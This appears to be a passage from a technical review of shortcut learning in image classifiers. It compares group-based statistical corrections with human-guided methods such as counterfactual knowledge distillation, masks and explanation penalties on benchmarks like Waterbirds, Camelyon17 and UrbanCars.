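The average loss on UrbanCars combines 12 gains and 13 losses, with large changes in both directions. Model size mattered more when the background and object both agreed with the car (a correlation of 0.52) than when both conflicted with it (0.16). Larger models may therefore be better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. Still, the best model reached 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group and 89.2% on the worst CelebA group without any training on either task. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% ranged from 31.2% to 86.4% on UrbanCars, so ordinary accuracy is a poor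 guide to how much a model relies on shortcuts.

Sarridis and colleagues attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful selection of training data, but their evidence is mixed. The 25-point figure compares models trained on one curated dataset (78.7% on UrbanCars) with models trained on one unfiltered dataset of similar size (54.1%), and those models also differ in other ways. Models trained on two other curated datasets of about that size averaged 62.8% and 49.7%. Models trained on a filtered and an unfiltered set from the same pool, with a billion images each, averaged 62.0% in both cases.

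Vision-language models that answer questions show similar failures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. None of the 15 models they tested scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The scores on the misleading questions are lower than a fair sample would give, because the questions were selected from GPT-4o's failures. But o3, a later OpenAI model that played no part in the selection, also dropped from 85% on ordinary questions to 50% on newly generated images with the same misleading cues. The models are now at least a year and a half old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

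Yang and colleagues also found that training on varied examples of misleading cues transferred to new cues. One small model's score on cues absent from its training data rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, while its general performance fell by about 14 points. Training on broad data can evidently make a model ignore some shortcuts, though here people had selected the data for that purpose.

Errors on such tests don't always come from the suspected shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's errors on the CounterAnimals benchmark to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species, rather than to unusual backgrounds, the benchmark's original explanation. The background does seem to matter in other datasets. According to *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026), CLIP's features for background patches matched the text more closely than those for the bird in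 every group of Waterbirds.

### A decisive test for images

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that methods which do well on one benchmark often do poorly on another, so counting results across existing benchmarks can't settle the question. A better test would repeat Nastl and Hardt's comparison with images. Researchers would train one classifier on whole images and another on the same images with everything except the label-determining object replaced by grey, keeping the object at its original size. They would tune both without access to the test environments, then vary how far the correlation between context and label at test departs from training, from a slight weakening to a complete reversal.

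If context adds any information to the object, the theory predicts that the whole-image classifier will be more accurate than the object-only classifier under small shifts and less accurate under large ones. The useful result would be the size of shift at which the object-only classifier becomes more accurate. Researchers could compare that size with the shifts they measure between many real hospitals or camera sites, not just four or six. If nearly all of those shifts were smaller, the sceptics would be right about that task.

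Tests of pretrained models need one more control, because a test environment isn't new if the pretraining data included similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style from the training data, which takes a lot of resources. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) offers a less demanding substitute. It scores how closely a pretrained model already matches each test image to its label, then evaluates methods separately on the well-matched and poorly matched images. The poorly matched images need checking by hand, because most of the labels at the very lowest scores were wrong.

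## Does human guidance work better than statistical correction?

Statistical correction also depends on people. Someone has to record which hospital an X-ray came from, note whether each bird stands on land or water, or assemble a validation set with groups of equal size. Human guidance and statistical correction differ in the kind and amount of knowledge they require.

| Method | What must be known beforehand | Who can supply it | Shortcuts it can reach |
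|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Which environment each image comes from | Whoever collected the data | Those whose relation to the label varies between environments |
| Group DRO | The shortcut, and its value in every image | An annotator, or existing records | The named one, if the data contain exceptions |
| Last-layer refitting | The shortcut, and its value in a small set of images | An annotator, or existing records | The named one, if the network has also learned the right features |
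| Just Train Twice | The shortcut, and its value in the validation images | An annotator, or existing records | The named one, if the first network misclassifies the exceptions |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | The shortcut, and its value in some images | An annotator, or an analyst who groups attribution maps | One that matches a single direction in the features |
| Masks | Where the evidence or the shortcut lies | Someone who knows the subject | Those located apart from the evidence |
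| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) | The correct label of an altered image | An expert in the subject | Any that the image generator visibly changes |

Group methods need someone who already knows the shortcut, but labelling it is often easy: anyone can record whether a follicle is large. CFKD doesn't require knowing the shortcut, but its teacher must be able to count the cell layers. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use the same labels as Group DRO, although they are usually classed as human guidance because they grew out of research on explaining networks. Comparing them with Group DRO therefore tests how well each method uses those labels.

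### A comparison with very few exceptions

The broadest comparison so far is *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender (2026). It applied five methods to the Square, smiling, blond-hair, Camelyon17 and follicle tasks described earlier. For each dataset, all five methods started from the same ResNet-18, which had learned the shortcut through ordinary training.

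Every dataset except the follicle one had 1,000 images and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, it agreed in 98% of one class and half of the other. In both versions, the rarest groups had eight training images and two validation images. Four of the methods received true labels for the shortcut. CFKD received none, and an oracle network evaluated its altered images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

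| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last-layer refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Square, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
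| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |

CFKD came first in six of the nine rows. It beat Group DRO by an average of 18.3 percentage points on the artificial squares and the portraits, but by an average of 1.7 points on the three medical rows. CFKD's worst-group accuracy was lower than Group DRO's on two of those medical rows (45.9% against 53.9%, and 36.2% against 75.6%) and equal on the third (66.7%).

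The 36.2% on asymmetric Camelyon17 was lower than the uncorrected network's 42.1%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images and found them plausible, but without training in histopathology they couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Group DRO and P-ClArC were the only methods that improved average accuracy in every row.

Each row rests on a single starting network, so small differences mean little. All the tasks have two classes and one intended shortcut.

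### Why the explanation-based methods came out ahead

Group DRO and last-layer refitting can give eight exceptions more weight, but neither can make the exceptions more varied. In most cases, the starting network had also memorised these exceptions. It already classified all 32 images available for refitting correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend refitting on images that the network hasn't trained on. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would have the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened refitting. In the follicle data, the smallest group had 93 training images, and the starting network correctly classified only 81.6% of the refitting set. Refitting scored 1.2 points below CFKD on the follicle test set, which had about 150 images. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage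 because it normally trains a network from the start, but in this comparison it had to correct one that was already trained.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC need the eight exceptions only to estimate one direction in the features, and can then apply the correction to every image. CFKD makes new exceptions by producing altered versions of the images. It produced four for each of the 1,000 images, so a human teacher would have had to make 4,000 judgments, compared with 1,000 yes-or-no labels for Group DRO.

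The oracle that produced these verdicts was trained on a dataset with groups of equal size. Delzer and Bender didn't let last-layer refitting use extra images because they considered that an unfair advantage, but the oracle was trained on just such images. The experiment therefore doesn't compare the methods on equal information.

A better starting network also narrows the gap. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, the 2025 paper that developed the current version of CFKD, repeated the Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images. CFKD led last-layer refitting by 6.8 points with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, by 2.3 points with a fine-tuned UNI, and by 1.6 points with UNI's features fixed.

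### When nobody has labelled the shortcut

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels found through SpRAy, which groups attribution maps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On these five, switching from true labels to SpRAy labels lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points for Group DRO, 3.2 for P-ClArC, 3.4 for RR-ClArC and 3.9 for refitting.

The labels found were almost perfect for the squares, where the shortcut is the brightness of the background. On the symmetric smiling task, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold copyright tag belonged there. On the blond-hair task, the maps often grouped by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, the maps highlighted a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to occur in only one class. These may well be real shortcuts, but nobody had labels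 to check them.

The labels also depended on human judgment. Clustering programs almost never produced a usable division, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on a plot of the maps. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same groups.

### Two validation images per group

Most of these methods have settings, which Delzer and Bender chose by average group accuracy on the validation images. If a group has two images, the result on one of them changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the average by 12.5.

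A wide search makes this worse. Suppose a setting produces a network that is right on 40% of each rare group. In the symmetric version, it gets all four rare validation images right with a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. If a search covers 100 such settings and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.4⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 93%.

RR-ClArC had the largest search, with penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 million. On the smiling task with found labels, the selected network scored 57.0%, although another of the 20 best candidates would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the follicles. Changing only how the direction was estimated would have given 81.1%, but selecting by validation accuracy led to the worse choice.

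Group DRO had few settings to tune and refitting had none, so there were fewer chances of selecting a failed model that scored well by luck. CFKD avoided this problem by using feedback accuracy, the share of altered images that the teacher accepts. This measure can use hundreds of altered validation images, but it is only as reliable as the teacher and the image generator.

### Who has tested the winning method

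Bender is the lead author of the papers that introduced and developed CFKD, and Delzer is an author of the 2025 paper. The two comparisons aren't separate confirmations, because their main tables overlap on 30 accuracies and 24 of those are identical, including all five for CFKD.

The two papers' results differ mostly on last-layer refitting. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% in 2025 to 63.2% in 2026 on symmetric Camelyon17, but rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles. CFKD beats refitting on the follicles by 10.6 points in one paper and 1.2 in the other. The choice of refitting images and settings can evidently matter more than the choice between methods.

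*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025), another test from Bender's group, again uses oracle networks in place of experts. Tests of CFKD by other groups are hard to find. Friedrich and colleagues' comparison of six methods covers masks and attribution maps but not CFKD.

### Better explanations, same behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested masks more rigorously. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a background category paired with the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

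They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. In both cases a mask marked the clothing in every image, and four objectives used it in different ways. Each was added to the ordinary loss:

- **Sufficiency** trains the network to give the correct label when only the clothing is visible.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give every class the same probability when the clothing is covered.
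- **Invariance** penalises the share of the attribution map that lies outside the clothing.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the map and the mask.

The first pair changes the images the network learns from, and the second pair changes its explanations. For ResNet18, sufficiency raised accuracy on test images with random shortcuts by an average of 4.8 points. The objectives that act on the map raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, although they increased the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 points. The pattern was similar for the vision transformer, which started from a higher accuracy and had less to gain.

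These averages include weak correlations, where there was little to correct. They are also optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each objective's weight by its accuracy on the same test images. Even with this favourable choice of weight, the map objectives produced only a small gain.

Another test showed the models the clothing alone and the shortcut alone. Sufficiency shifted ResNet18's reliance towards the clothing most reliably when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly correlated background. It had less effect with the colour cast, which also tints the clothing and so remains when the rest of the picture is removed. The map objectives had smaller and less consistent effects.

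### How a network can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

A gradient-based map records how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Replacing a corner square is a large change. Suppose c is 0 for a green square and 1 for a red one, and the score for a class is

f = S + 4(3c² − 2c³),

where S is the evidence from the clothing. Changing the square from green to red adds 4 to the score. But the slope with respect to c is 24c(1 − c), which is zero at both 0 and 1. If the training images contain only these two colours, the map is blank over the square, and a penalty on the map finds nothing to correct.

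The network can also reduce the invariance penalty without relying less on the square, because the penalty depends on the share of the map outside the clothing rather than the amount. If the sensitivities add up to 4 on the clothing and 4 on the square, half of the map is on the clothing. Raising the clothing total to 12 increases that share to 75% without weakening the square's influence. The network can do this by adding a positive weight to one clothing pixel and an equal negative weight to its neighbour. Both pixels then look important on the map, but their effects nearly cancel wherever neighbouring pixels have similar values.

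Ross and colleagues' penalty acts on the amount, so this second way of avoiding the penalty does not work. That may partly explain why it restored accuracy so well in Friedrich and colleagues' corner-patch tests. The pictures in those tests also had no photographic background to interfere with classification.

In either case, the shortcut still predicts the label in the training images, so using it lowers the ordinary loss, and training favours any use of it that the map doesn't show. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

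They also checked whether the maps described the networks correctly by deleting each map's highest-ranked pixels and seeing how soon the prediction changed. In one case, they combined all four objectives to train ResNet18 on images whose corner square matched the label 95% of the time. The network became more accurate without the shortcut, relied less on the square and produced maps that concentrated on the clothing. Yet the maps did worse on the deletion test, probably because they had changed more than the network's behaviour had. A developer who trains a network on its maps can no longer use the same maps as an independent check.

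In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two. Each training picture also had a box in one of the bottom corners, and its position indicated the correct class. In the validation images, the box was in the opposite corner. Ordinary training produced an AUC of 0, meaning the network ranked every pair of images from different classes in the wrong order.

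When Viviano and colleagues shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses during training, the network generalised, even though its saliency maps still highlighted the box in unshuffled images. The shuffling had prevented it from learning a link between the box and the label. Penalising the gradients moved the maps away from the box and stopped the network from relying on it, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across the methods, better maps mostly went with better accuracy in this artificial task. In medical images with a shortcut based on hospital or camera view, they found no strong relation between the two.

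### Changing the data or changing the explanation

Explanation-based methods did well in one 2026 comparison and explanation penalties did poorly in the other, but these results are compatible. CFKD uses an explanation to discover what the network relies on and then changes the training data, without rewarding the network for producing a better explanation. Like sufficiency, altered copies and even Group DRO, it makes the shortcut less useful for lowering the training loss.

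RR-ClArC lies in between. It penalises sensitivity to a feature direction that people have identified with labelled images, rather than to a region of the picture. It came second on average in Delzer and Bender's comparison, but its results depended heavily on its settings, as one would expect if a penalty works only when it happens to cover the ways the network uses the shortcut.

### Matching the method to the shortcut and the budget

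If the shortcut is known and the data contain at least several dozen exceptions, group methods are the better choice. Group DRO and last-layer refitting removed nearly all the harm on Waterbirds, where the rarest group had 56 training images and the networks were pretrained. The labels may already exist, for example if every X-ray comes with a record of its hospital. Both methods also need little computation. Refitting took a few epochs in Delzer and Bender's tests, and Group DRO never took more than two hours. CFKD needed the most computation of the five methods because it has to train an image generator and then produce thousands of pictures.

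Statistical correction takes more annotation work as exceptions become rarer. To collect 93 exceptions per class, the number that made refitting competitive on the follicles, an annotator would have to look through about 930 images of each class if 10% are exceptions, and 4,650 if 2% are. At the lower rate, giving 4,000 verdicts on altered images is no longer more work, provided that an expert can judge them and a good generator is available. Group labels are useless if there are no exceptions at all.

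Masks work well for a known shortcut that occupies its own region of the image. In the corner-patch tests by Friedrich and colleagues, the input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images, while training on altered copies needed considerably more. The penalty also repaired networks that had already learned the shortcut. Still, a developer with enough masks should use them to alter the images and judge the result on images where the shortcut is absent or reversed.

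Masks can't isolate brightness, colour or size. If one of these is the known shortcut, randomly varying it in the training images is simpler than asking an expert for thousands of verdicts. CFKD is most useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

Human guidance may also be starting to require less work from the expert. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a 2026 follow-up from Bender's group, the expert makes one decision for each kind of change instead of one for each picture. The program starts with a public list of 6,144 directions in a pretrained model's features and ranks them by how often an edit along each one reverses the classifier's decision.

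One classifier distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Its highest-ranked direction unrelated to the cars themselves was a central view down a receding railway track. Correcting it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. The automatic name for this direction was only "tracks", so a person had to look at the edited pictures to see that the classifier relied on the viewpoint and to decide that it shouldn't.
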